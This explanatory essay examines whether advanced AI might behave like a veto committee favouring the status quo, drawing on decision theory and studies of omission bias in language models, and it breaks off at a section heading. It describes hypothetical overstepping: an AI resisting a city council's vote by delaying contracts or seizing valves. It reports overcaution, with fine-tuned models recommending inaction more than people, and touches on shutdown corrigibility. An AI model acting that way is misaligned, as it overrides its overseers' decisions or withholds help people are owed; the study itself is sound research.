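# Whether AI systems would favour the status quo like deadlocked committees, and what that means for alignment

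## The question and the ideas it rests on

People who worry about advanced AI often picture it as a maximiser, a system that scores every possible outcome and tries to bring about the one with the highest score. Alternatively, an AI might have several standards of value and change the world only when the change meets all of them. Such a system would behave like a committee whose members each hold a veto, which mostly leaves things as they are. Whether advanced AI would work this way, and whether people would be safer if it did, is an open question in decision theory (the study of how agents should choose) and in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want from them).

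Suppose a city asks an AI to reorganise its water supply. The AI judges any arrangement by three standards: cost to households, reliability in drought and the health of the river. It has found two plans, one to dam the river for a reservoir and one to repair leaking pipes. The table shows how the AI expects each plan to score on each standard, with today's arrangement at zero.

| Plan | Cost | Drought | River | Sum |
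|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build the reservoir | +3.2 | +4.6 | −3.4 | +4.4 |
| Repair the pipes | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |

The reservoir scores are averages of the possible results, weighted by their probability. On cost, for instance, the AI estimates an 80% chance that the dam comes in on budget (+5) and a 20% chance that it overruns (−4), so the score is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−4) = 3.2.

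A system that adds up each row builds the reservoir, because the gains elsewhere outweigh the damage to the river. A system that requires a plan to meet every standard repairs the pipes, because the reservoir fails on the river. If the reservoir were the only plan on offer, the first system would still build it, but the second would do nothing, however cheap the dam became.

### The terms

The adding system is an expected utility maximiser. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the standard formula for the expected utility of an act *a*:

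EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*)

Here *s* runs over the possible states of the world, Cr(*s*) is the agent's degree of belief in each state, and U(*s*, *a*) is how desirable the agent finds the result of doing *a* in that state. The agent picks the act with the highest total. A bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an expected value of £3, so a maximiser who cares only about pounds takes it over a guaranteed £2. For Bales's purposes, the system only has to act as if it followed the formula, whether or not the formula describes anything inside it.

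A maximiser has complete preferences, which means that for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The adding system can rank the two plans because 4.4 is more than 3. The vetoing system has incomplete preferences. It prefers neither the reservoir nor today's arrangement, but it is not indifferent between them either. An agent that was indifferent between two plans would choose whichever one became slightly cheaper, whereas the vetoing system would still have no preference if the dam became slightly cheaper. Decision theorists call a lack of preference that survives such small changes a preferential gap.

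Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that gaps of this kind are found everywhere in ordinary life, yet orthodox decision theory treats people who have such gaps as irrational and so offers them no advice.

A subagent is a part of a system that an observer can describe as having complete preferences of its own. In the water case, the river standard is a subagent that ranks every plan by what happens to the river. A veto committee is a set of subagents that makes a change only if none of them objects, which is how the second system treats its three standards. A Pareto improvement is a change that is better for at least one member and worse for none, like the pipe repairs. The committee is deadlocked when no available change is acceptable to every member, as when the dam is the only option.

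Partial value agreement means that an AI's values match human values in some respects but not in others. Suppose an AI cares about drought, as the residents do, but also likes long straight pipes, which nobody intended. If it adds its scores for the two together, enough straight pipe can outweigh any number of dry taps. Veto committees are of interest mostly because they prevent this. If the AI's concern about drought can veto plans, the AI will reject any plan that leaves the taps dry, however much straight pipe it includes.

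A gap in an agent's preferences does not by itself keep the agent where it is. An agent with no preference between the dam and the present arrangement could toss a coin. The economist Truman Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), which had circulated since 1986, dropped the requirement that preferences be complete and added a separate assumption of inertia, under which the agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers. Without this assumption, choices between incomparable options would be arbitrary. Bewley thought inertia was compatible with rationality but denied that rationality requires it. So anyone who expects an AI with several standards to stay put must explain both why its preferences would have gaps and why those gaps would lead it to keep the status quo.

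### Four things that go by the name of status-quo bias

The phrase "status-quo bias" comes from research on human choice. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) reported experiments in which people stuck disproportionately with the status quo, and found the same pattern in faculty members' choices of health plans and retirement programmes. They defined the status quo broadly, as doing nothing or keeping to a current or earlier decision. Later writers have extended the phrase further, and it now covers at least four different things. An AI in charge of a city's water would act very differently depending on which one applied.

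One is a preference for the current state simply because it is the current state. In *The endowment effect, loss aversion, and status quo bias*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) describe an economist who bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle that, years later, would sell for $200 at auction. The economist sometimes drinks a bottle, but will neither sell any at the auction price nor buy more at that price. They attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency for giving something up to hurt more than getting it would please.

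An AI with this kind of preference would value the present water network because it is the present one. If the city council voted to replace the network, the AI would have a reason to actively resist the change. It might argue against the vote, delay the contracts or, if it were capable enough, take control of the valves. Such an AI could be an orthodox expected utility maximiser that scores outcomes by how closely they resemble the present, and the more capable it was, the harder it would be to change anything.

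Inertia under incomplete preferences gives the present no such bonus. The present matters only as the agent's starting point. If the dam had already been standing, the same three-standard committee would have refused to remove it, because removal would help the river but make things worse by the other two standards. The economist with the Bordeaux fits both this description and the previous one, so a refusal to trade reveals little about the reason for it. An AI with inertia would decline to start the reservoir but would carry out the pipe repairs. Its response to the council's vote would depend on whether its baseline is today's network or the one the council is about to build.

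*Status Quo Bias* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2010), a wiki entry, describes the reversal test, a well-known check for status-quo bias. When someone objects to moving a quantity in one direction, the test asks whether moving it the other way would be good. If that would be bad too, the objector needs strong reasons to think the present value is the best one, at least locally. A veto committee often fails this test because it refuses both to raise and to lower the level of a reservoir without having such reasons. But the test assumes a single scale on which some level is best. When the standards conflict and have no ranking, refusing both moves is not a sign of a mistake.

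Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. It differs from status quo bias, which is a preference for the present state, but the two are hard to tell apart in most experiments because doing nothing also preserves the status quo. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron (1992) separated them with scenarios in which change happens unless someone acts. Their subjects preferred inaction even when it brought change. They also reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that followed from action, whether or not the action had preserved the status quo. No status quo bias appeared in a matching task that called for no action. Ritov and Baron concluded that omission bias accounts for at least part of the status quo bias observed in earlier research.

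Suppose an AI knows that a water main will burst tonight and flood forty homes. It could prevent the flood by closing a valve, but that would cut off water to ten homes. If its omission bias is strong enough, it will leave the valve open and let the forty homes flood. An AI that valued the current state would probably close the valve, because the flood would change the neighbourhood more.

The last of the four mixes low effort with attachment to one's own earlier plan. The entry *Status quo bias* on BehavioralEconomics.com lists earlier commitments, sunk costs and the wish to avoid regret among the possible causes that Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggested. It also gives an example from university health insurance, where a plan with clearly better premiums and deductibles gained ground among new employees. Far fewer longer-serving employees took it, although switching would have cost them little.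 An AI with this trait might hand back the existing pipe layout with light edits because that was the least work. Or it might learn halfway through building the dam that repairs would have been better, and keep building out of attachment to its plan, even though that plan changes the city.

Bewley's inertia comes close to this, since in one version of the theory the initial position is whatever the agent had planned before a new option appeared. But Bewley's agent drops the plan once a better option appears.

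Of the four, only inertia has the structure of a veto committee. In the right circumstances, any of the other three could also lead an AI to leave something alone, so seeing it do so is only weak evidence that it has that structure.

### Where the question came from

The usual worry about advanced AI starts from an argument that competent agents become maximisers, which Bales traces to Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of AI. As Bales presents it, an agent whose preferences break certain rules, including completeness, will accept a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss. Developers and markets will put great effort into making AI competent, and a competent system would not accept such trades. Advanced AI will therefore satisfy the rules, and a mathematical theorem shows that any agent that satisfies them acts as if it maximised expected utility.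 The worry is that if this utility leaves out something people care about, a powerful maximiser has no reason to spare it.

Bales argues that this fails as it stands. Nobody has shown that breaking one of the rules, continuity, leads to a sure loss. Avoiding every possible exploitation also has drawbacks, and the benefit is small if no one is in a position to exploit the weakness. Many company boards, for example, decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences (the board favours X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X), yet they survive in highly competitive markets. This example is weak support for veto committees in particular. Bales suspects that the argument from exploitation does work for completeness, the rule a veto committee breaks, though he leaves the matter unsettled.

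The alternative came from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, whose *Why Subagents?* (2019) described an agent that keeps pepperoni pizza when it has pepperoni and mushroom when it has mushroom. No one can drain its money by offering swaps back and forth, because it refuses them all. No single score over toppings can describe this behaviour, but a committee whose members must all agree to any change describes it well. Wentworth argued that such committees could replace maximisers in most places where theorists used them. He was thinking more about financial markets and human minds than about AI safety. The behaviour was much like the one Bewley had described 33 years earlier, though Bewley's agent consults a set of probability estimates rather than a set of values.

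In the comments below the post, one reader asked whether an AI would become much easier to correct if a single subagent vetoed every plan that kept people from reaching the off switch. A difficulty raised in the same thread is that this subagent is itself a maximiser, so somebody still has to work out how to write a maximiser that leaves the switch alone. Others thought one subagent with the right values might be enough protection.

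Wentworth has since changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argued that the members of such a committee would do better by striking bargains that fill the gaps in the committee's preferences. A contest entry by the philosopher Elliott Thornley prompted their paper. Thornley wanted to use incomplete preferences to build AI that lets people shut it down. He continued the project after Wentworth's retraction and set out a revised version in *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024).

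### The chain of claims

The hope that inertia makes AI safer depends on four claims.

1. Inertia arises. Advanced AI systems, as developers actually build and train them, come to have several standards of value and to leave the current state only when all of them approve.
2. It resembles committee deadlock. What people know about parliaments, boards and councils that get stuck is a fair guide to how such a system would behave.
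3. It lasts. A capable system would not bargain, commit or modify itself out of its vetoes.
4. It protects people when values agree only in part. A system that shares some human values and lacks others would be held back from the changes people would most regret.

The claims are not equally important. If the second is wrong, human committees are no longer useful evidence, but an AI might still have inertia for other reasons. If the third is wrong, any protection is temporary and would probably end just as the system became capable enough to be dangerous. The fourth could be wrong even if the other three are right, because a veto can block action that a city may need when its reservoirs are running dry.

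## How a set of vetoes keeps an agent where it is

The first claim in that chain, that inertia arises, needs an exact account of what inertia is. Give an agent *n* members, each with its own utility function, u₁ to uₙ, that scores every option. Then:

*x* beats *y* if uᵢ(*x*) ≥ uᵢ(*y*) for every member *i*, and uᵢ(*x*) > uᵢ(*y*) for at least one.

In other words, moving from *y* to *x* is a Pareto improvement. The agent compares each new option with its current state, *s*. If the option beats *s*, the agent moves and the option becomes the new *s*. Otherwise the agent stays.

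### Two members and four offers

Two members are enough to show how this works. Write (2, 2) for a state to which both members give a score of 2.

| Current state | Offer | Member 1 | Member 2 | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | gains 1 | loses 1 | refuses |
| (2, 2) | (3.2, 1.1) | gains 1.2 | loses 0.9 | refuses |
| (2, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) | gains 0.5 | gains 0.5 | accepts |
| (3, 1) | (2, 2) | loses 1 | gains 1 | refuses |

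Both members prefer (3.2, 1.1) to (3, 1), so it is a sweetened version of that offer. At (2, 2), member 2 still vetoes it because 1.1 is less than 2. There is therefore a preferential gap between (2, 2) and (3, 1), like the one between the dam and today's arrangement.

In the last row, the members' scores for the two states are the same as in the first row, but the agent starts at (3, 1) instead of (2, 2). It does not move in either case.

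No single utility function fits these choices. Suppose the agent moves exactly when some function U goes up. The agent refuses to move from (2, 2) to (3, 1) or back, so U must be equal at those two points. It also refuses to move from (2, 2) to (3.2, 1.1) or back, so U must be equal at those two points as well. U is then the same at (3, 1) and (3.2, 1.1). But the agent does move from (3, 1) to (3.2, 1.1), so U must be higher at (3.2, 1.1), which is a contradiction.

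The starting point also limits where the agent can end up. Suppose the two scores cannot add up to more than 5. An agent that starts at (2, 2) will take any improvement that lowers neither member's score, so it can finish anywhere between (2, 3) and (3, 2). If it starts at (3, 1), it can finish anywhere between (3, 2) and (4, 1). The two ranges share only the point (3, 2). Once the agent reaches the limit, it is deadlocked, because any further gain for one member is a loss for the other.

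When every member has a veto, adding members usually makes change less likely. If each member is as likely to gain as to lose from a change, and their verdicts are independent, two members will both approve a quarter of all changes, and ten will all approve about one in a thousand. Members with similar interests agree far more often, so the number of members matters less than how much their interests conflict.

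### A maximiser with a bonus for staying

A single maximiser can look much the same if it gets a bonus for staying put. It has one utility function u and moves from *s* to *x* only when u(*x*) > u(*s*) + *b*, where *b* is the bonus. The economics paper *Costly switching from a status quo* (2018) studies such agents, which maximise utility minus the cost of switching, and finds that they show status-quo bias.

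Let *u* be the sum of the two scores and let the bonus *b* be 0.5. The current state (2, 2) scores 4, so an offer must score more than 4.5. The agent refuses (3, 1), which scores 4, and (3.2, 1.1), which scores 4.3. It accepts (2.5, 2.5), which scores 5. If it starts at (3, 1), it refuses (2, 2). These choices match the veto committee's in all four rows of the table, and any bonus of at least 0.3 and less than 1 would produce them.

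The two agents choose differently when offers are larger or smaller. The maximiser accepts (10, 1), because 11 is far more than 4.5, but the committee refuses it and would refuse even (1,000, 1). The committee accepts (2.1, 2.1), which is a little better for everyone, while the maximiser refuses it because the gain of 0.2 is smaller than the bonus.

One test is to make things slightly worse by one standard, keep improving them by the other, and see whether the agent ever moves. But a maximiser will also refuse every offer if its bonus for the status quo outweighs anything the tester can offer. A maximiser may also care about one good so much more than another that no amount of the second makes up for losing any of the first. Economists call such preferences lexicographic. An agent with them will refuse any trade that reduces the first good but accept even a tiny gain in it at the expense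 of the second, so the tester should try trades in both directions.

A test that uses only small offers avoids these problems. The agent starts at (3, 1) and is offered (3.1, 1.05), then (3.2, 1.1). It starts again at (3, 1) and is offered (2, 2). It then starts at (2, 2) and is offered (3.2, 1.1). A veto committee accepts the first two offers and refuses the other two. No maximiser with a fixed bonus *b* can do this, whatever its utility function. If it accepted the first two offers, (3.2, 1.1) would have to be worth over 2*b* more than (3, 1). If it refused the other two, (2, 2) would be worth at most *b* more than (3, 1), and (3.2, 1.1) at most *b* more than (2, 2), so (3.2, 1.1) could be worth at most 2*b* more than (3, 1), which is a contradiction.

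Loss aversion is the usual psychological explanation of status-quo bias, but it can also make people less likely to choose something once they own it. *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) gives an example using the standard mathematical model, in which losses count double and each extra dollar of gain counts for a little less. Someone who starts with nothing chooses a mug and $100 over $103 and no mug. If the same person starts with the mug and $100, they trade them for the $103. In the first choice, the extra $3 adds little on top of a $100 gain. In the second, the $3 is the whole gain, so it counts for more and outweighs the doubled loss of the mug. A committee with one member who cares only about mugs and one who cares only about money would keep the mug, because the first member would veto the trade.

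### What the economists worked out

Economists studied this model for decades before anyone applied it to AI. Bewley's agent has many probability estimates and accepts a change only if it looks better on every one of them. For example, someone who thinks the chance of a drought is between 30% and 50% will pay up to 30p for a ticket that is worth £1 if the drought comes, and will sell such a ticket for 50p or more. At 40p they will neither buy nor sell.

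In the strictest form of the theory, inertia applies only to options that take the agent by surprise. An agent that foresaw every option would settle on a plan for its whole life at the start, and Bewley grants that it could just as rationally choose a plan it cannot rank against its starting position. Looser versions cover options the agent expected, or had never thought about. Bewley considered complete planning impossible and did not think powerful computers would change this, because planners lack imagination. If he is wrong, and an advanced AI is surprised less often than people are, strict inertia would hold it back less often.

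Caution alone does not produce inertia. Bewley contrasts his rule with one from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, under which an agent judges each option by its lowest expected value across all the probability estimates. An agent that judged each option by its members' lowest score would leave (3, 1) for (2, 2), because the lowest score rises from 1 to 2. That agent can rank every pair of options.

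Masatlioglu and Ok put the conflict in the agent's values. Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, set out to build a theory of rational choice that allows for status-quo bias and has the ordinary theory as a special case. Their later paper simplified the assumptions. It supposes that there are finitely many options and that an agent's choices meet three conditions:

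- With the status quo held fixed, the agent chooses consistently from larger and smaller menus.
- The agent leaves the status quo only for something it would strictly prefer if neither were the status quo, and an option good enough to choose from a menu becomes the only choice when it is itself the status quo.
- A status quo that is worse than everything else on offer has no influence on the choice.

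Masatlioglu and Ok proved that an agent meets these conditions exactly when some list of criteria describes it as a veto committee. An observer could therefore establish from an agent's choices alone that it behaves like such a committee. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, did something similar for Bewley's version. Bewley had assumed gaps and inertia and worked out the behaviour. Ortoleva instead derived the gaps from a bias towards the status quo and some standard conditions.

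By the same theorem, when several options get past the vetoes, the agent picks the one with the highest total score. For example, if it is at (2, 2) and is offered (2.5, 2.5) and (2, 4), it takes (2, 4). The agent maximises as hard as any other within the region that its members allow.

When there is no status quo, the vetoes don't apply and the agent maximises the total. On this model, an AI designing the water supply for a town that hasn't been built yet would add up each option's scores on its three standards and might well choose the dam.

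*Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias* (Gerasimou, 2012) gives a different account of choices without a status quo. When there is a status quo, the paper uses the familiar rule. The agent keeps what it has unless it prefers something else on offer, in which case it takes one of the preferred options that nothing else on offer beats. Gerasimou distinguishes keeping a status quo from deferring a choice. Someone who has an insurance policy and declines to swap it is keeping a status quo, while someone with no insurance who buys neither of two policies because they can't decide between them is deferring.

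In Gerasimou's 2015 version of the paper, an agent with no relevant status quo defers when it cannot rank any two of its options. It chooses once it finds an option that beats at least one other and that nothing beats. This makes it easy to steer with decoys. It defers between (2, 2) and (3.2, 1.1), but if (3, 1) is added, it picks (3.2, 1.1), because that option beats (3, 1). Such decoys do not move an agent that already has a status quo to keep. If its status quo is (2, 2), it stays there, because (3.2, 1.1) still does not beat (2, 2).

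### Vetoes with some slack, and gambles

A member might tolerate a small loss. Masatlioglu and Ok describe agents that will give up at most a fixed amount of each good in any one move. If that amount is zero, the agent accepts no loss of any good. As the amount grows, the agent turns into an ordinary maximiser, with many cases in between.

In these intermediate cases, small permitted losses can add up to one that a member would have blocked. If both members tolerate a loss of up to 1 as long as the total goes up, the agent can go from (2, 2) to (3.2, 1.1), and then to (4.5, 0.2). Member 2 loses 0.9 each time. It would have blocked a single loss of 1.8, but it measures each loss from its latest score. Under strict vetoes, no member ever falls below its starting score, however many changes with certain outcomes the committee accepts. Much of the appeal of vetoes as a safeguard rests on this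 property, and even a small tolerance for losses removes it.

Under strict vetoes, an agent can accept a gamble even though it would refuse each of the possible outcomes if offered directly. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) gives an example with a shopper who has no settled rate of exchange between apples and oranges. To adapt it to the numbers used here, suppose the agent is at (2, 2) and can toss a coin that leads to (6, 0) or (0, 6). Each member expects a score of 3, so both approve the toss. But if either outcome were offered directly, the member left with 0 would veto it.

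Lederman argues that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers at least one possible result of the first to at least one possible result of the second. This principle sounds hard to deny, but Lederman proves that it conflicts with independence, a standard axiom of decision theory, when preferences have gaps of this kind. Independence requires an agent that prefers one gamble to another to keep that preference when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion. Lederman gives up independence and shows that a consistent theory remains. Designers who wanted vetoes to offer protection would have to decide whether members vote on averages or on the possible results. The water AI in the opening example uses averages, so it could approve a plan with a real chance of ruining the river.

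### Refusing as a defence against bad trades

Behavioural economists usually explain people's reluctance to trade by assuming that their preferences change with what they own. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objected that this treats one person as a set of different agents, which makes it impossible to say whether a decision leaves the person better or worse off. If preferences stay fixed but leave some pairs of options unranked, keeping the status quo is consistent with self-interest, and there is no reason to expect people to stop doing it.

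Mandler's book *Economics without Preferences* defends this view, and its *Introduction* uses a sequence of trades to show why the refusals are useful. In the numbers used here, an agent has (3.2, 1.1) and is offered (2, 2), which it cannot rank against what it has. If it swaps on a whim, and then swaps (2, 2) for (3, 1) on another whim, it ends up worse off by both standards than when it started. An agent with inertia avoids this loss by refusing the first swap, even though its choices look inconsistent to an economist who reads a preference into every choice.

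Bewley had made a similar point about losing series of trades like this, known as money pumps. Under inertia, every move is an improvement by the agent's own standards, so a series of moves can never return the agent to where it started.

The *Introduction* goes further and claims that an agent which declines swaps it cannot rank and accepts all those it prefers will never end up with something worse than it could have reached by trading differently. This is too strong if the agent looks only one step ahead. Suppose it has (3, 1) and can get to (3.2, 1.1) only by way of (2, 2). It refuses the first step and misses an improvement that both members want. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls an agent unexploitable if nobody can force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never passes up a sure gain. Inertia makes an agent unexploitable but not opportunistic. Wentworth changed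 his mind in *Why Not Subagents?* because of missed gains like this, which members could avoid by making binding contracts with each other.

### Wentworth's committee and the example of markets

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* draws an agent's preferences as a diagram in which each option is a dot and arrows lead from each option to the ones the agent prefers. If the number of options is finite and no path of arrows leads in a circle, some committee with vetoes has exactly the preferences shown. Where no path joins two options, Wentworth thinks the agent has a real tendency to keep whichever one it has, rather than a preference between them that nobody has discovered yet.

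This reading lets Wentworth describe agents whose choices depend on their history. For example, a traveller might prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" count as separate states. The traveller cannot switch between these two states and has no preference between them.

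Wentworth's main real-world example is a market. A trade goes through only if everyone involved agrees, so each trader can veto a trade that would leave them worse off. What the market as a whole buys and sells depends on who has the money, which depends on earlier trades, so no single utility function describes a market in general. Traders do not spontaneously give each other their wealth, so the market has no preference between distributions of wealth and keeps the one it has.

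But in markets, millions of trades go through every day even though millions of people hold vetoes, because each trader cares only about their own goods and has no reason to block a trade between two strangers. The calculation about ten members assumed that every change matters to all of them. If each change matters to only two, about a quarter will pass however large the committee is. So an AI might have many standards, each with a veto, and still make many changes, provided each standard covered only a small part of the world. Deadlock requires standards that overlap. For example, almost any large water project affects both household bills and the river.

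### Is the committee really there?

One objection to Wentworth's account is that the agent stays where it is because of the requirement of unanimity, and that having subagents contributes very little. This is largely right, as Wentworth accepts. Two members who add up their scores form a maximiser. Three members who decide by majority might never settle. Starting from an option they score (2, 2, 2), they would vote for (3, 3, 1), then (4, 1, 2), then (1.5, 1.5, 3), and then (2, 2, 2) again, with two votes in favour of each change.

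Finding several competing drives in an AI is therefore not enough to show that it would resist change. Each drive must also be able to block a change by itself. Wentworth answers that a system may behave like a unanimous committee without looking like one, as markets do. People may also behave this way to some extent, if the parts of a mind that care most about a decision are strong enough to block it and the others don't interfere.

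Another objection is that the committee might have to be absurdly large. The order dimension of a set of preferences is the smallest number of members that can reproduce it. For the pizza eater in Wentworth's post it is two, one member for each topping, but it can be much higher. Suppose a city has ten old pumps and ten new ones, with each set numbered one to ten. An AI prefers every new pump to every old one, except that it cannot rank a new pump against the old pump with the same number.

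The committee can reproduce these preferences only if, for each pair of pumps, some member ranks the old pump above the new one. No member can do this for two pairs. Every member ranks new pump 1 above old pump 2 and new pump 2 above old pump 1, so a member that also ranked old 1 above new 1 and old 2 above new 2 would have a circular ranking. The committee therefore needs ten members for ten pairs, and a thousand for a thousand.

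There are far more possible states of the world than pumps. A world made of *k* parts, each with two possible conditions, has 2ᵏ states. If the order dimension grew faster than the logarithm of the number of states, the agent would eventually need more members than the world has parts. Masatlioglu and Ok point out that with infinitely many options, any finite number of members may be too few.

The reply is that real preferences have more structure than an arbitrary pattern of arrows, because people mostly care about a modest number of things, such as health, money and fairness, and tiny changes rarely matter much to them. A committee with only a few members can represent preferences built on a few such concerns. This structure seems plausible for people and for AI systems trained on what people write, but it is a guess, and nobody has proved a limit on the number of members. Such a structure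 would rule out exceptions that follow no general concern, as in the pump example.

Both objections matter less if the committee is only a description. The theorems establish that an agent chooses as if it had members with vetoes, just as Bales's maximiser only has to behave as if it calculated expected utility. An agent described as having a thousand members need not have a separate part for each one. Wentworth suspects that the members do correspond to real parts in systems shaped by selection, because a design built from subagents can vary in many ways without starting to waste resources. That is a conjecture, and behaviour alone is not enough to find the members inside a trained network.

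An agent's preferences can also have gaps without any conflict of values. In *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2020), the gaps come from complexity. The agent can put an exact value on a gamble with a few possible results, but when there are too many results, it can only judge the gamble better than some simple gambles and worse than others. If such an agent kept the status quo whenever it could not compare the options, it would refuse both an offer and a slightly sweetened one. A veto committee would describe this agent too, because any transitive set of preferences with gaps is what a group of complete rankings agree on.

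An agent that keeps the status quo because a plan is too complicated to evaluate would start making changes once it could handle more complicated plans. More computing power wouldn't have this effect on an agent whose standards really conflict, because it would already know exactly what the dam would do to the river.

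## How training could produce inertia and what tests of models show

If advanced AI systems turn out to have inertia, most of them will have picked it up by accident during training, because very few developers are trying to build a system that works like a veto committee.

Today's leading systems are large language models, which developers train in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Then, in fine-tuning, developers reward the model for following instructions, refusing harmful requests and, increasingly, finishing long tasks on a computer. Developers call a model an agent when it takes actions, such as running a web search, as well as answering questions.

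### Copying people and avoiding blame

Human writing is full of people who keep what they have, regret interfering, and blame those who act more than those who stand by. A model that learns to predict such writing might learn to make the same judgments. It could therefore acquire a preference for the status quo as such, an omission bias, or a reluctance to drop its own plans. It could also acquire inertia, if Mandler is right that people often refuse trades because their preferences are incomplete.

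Safety training would produce inertia in a different way. Suppose the people who rate a model's behaviour give +1 for a helpful action, −10 for a harmful one and 0 for a refusal. If the model expects an action to have a 90% chance of helping and a 10% chance of doing harm, its expected reward for acting is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, so it refuses. Harm caused by the refusal usually doesn't lower its reward, because the raters seldom see it. This would produce omission bias but not a veto, because a large enough benefit would still lead the model to act. If the helpful result were worth +2, for example, the expected reward for acting would rise to 0.8.

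*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports evidence that points to fine-tuning as a source of inertia. Its first study compared models with 285 people from a representative US sample. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1, and the questions included 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The models recommended doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

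Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, found the same bias in reworded dilemmas and in everyday ones from a Reddit forum. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives some of the effect sizes. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to do anything. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it only required carrying on as before. They leaned heavily towards inaction, but they had no veto on acting, which would have pushed their rate of choosing altruistic action close to zero.

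Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no". A model might say "no" both when asked whether to stay and when asked whether to leave. This bias ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points across the four models, compared with 4.6 points in people.

In their final study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. If the biases came from imitating people, these two versions should have had them too.

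This comparison covers only one model family, though, and it doesn't isolate the effect of penalties for harmful acts, because chatbot training also teaches many other things, including politeness and how to lay out an answer. A pretrained model may also answer so erratically that any bias in its answers is hard to see.

### A larger test of omission bias

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticised the earlier study on several grounds. Thirteen dilemmas are too few for reliable estimates for any one model. They all set the greatest overall benefit against moral rules, although moral conflicts take many other forms. The dilemmas came from research on people, with no systematic method for choosing ones likely to expose the bias. The models came from only a few families, and nobody had tried to reduce the bias.

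Their own test has 218 scenarios, each in two versions. In one scenario, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to put it down humanely. In the first version, the friend will do so only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. A model that favours putting the deer down will recommend speaking up in the first version and keeping quiet in the second. Lee and colleagues count omission bias only when a model recommends inaction in both versions, which here means letting the deer suffer in the first and letting the friend kill it in the second.

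The table shows results for nine of the 13 models they tested, as percentages of scenarios.

| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2 | 2.3 | 72.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 81.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 73.4 |
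| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 8.7 | 85.3 |

Lee and colleagues compared model sizes within three families, and in each family the larger models had less omission bias than the smaller ones. Grok, Gemini and GPT-4o chose to act in both versions more often than they chose not to act in both. GPT-4o was also one of the four models in the earlier study, so the size of the bias seems to depend a good deal on the scenarios.

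Lee and colleagues found more inaction in the scenarios they selected for moral disagreement than in those they rejected. To select them, they had GPT-4.1-mini answer 657 candidate pairs in the role of five kinds of moral philosopher, and kept the pairs where at least two philosophers consistently favoured opposite outcomes. On these, the eight models in the main test chose inaction in both versions 30% of the time on average. On a random sample of the rejected scenarios, the figure was 12%.

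A veto committee would show this pattern, since it chooses inaction more often when its standards conflict. In the deer scenario, a committee with one member opposed to suffering and another opposed to killing would not intervene in either version. But models might also choose inaction more often simply because the question is hard. A tester could distinguish these explanations by making one outcome slightly better and seeing whether the model still refuses to intervene. Inaction also always meant answering "no", so some of what Lee and colleagues count as omission bias could be the habit of saying "no" that Cheung and colleagues found.

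The effects of prompting suggest the lean towards inaction is not very stable. When Lee and colleagues told the eight models to think step by step, the average rate of inaction in both versions fell from 30% to 14%, though action in both rose from 6% to 14%. Asking the models to state a moral principle first cut the inaction rate to 21%. Asking them to argue against their first answer raised it to 40%, and asking them to imagine the opposite default raised it to 57%. None of these prompts changed the facts of the case, so the choices of a committee whose vetoes came from settled values should not have varied so much.

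*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* also links reasoning with a greater readiness to act. It reports how two OpenAI models responded when each was asked 1,000 times for advice on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5% of the time, while o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, did so 99.2% of the time.

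However, results from a single prompt format deserve caution. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral judgements could shift when the options' labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about language models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

### Little evidence on status-quo bias itself

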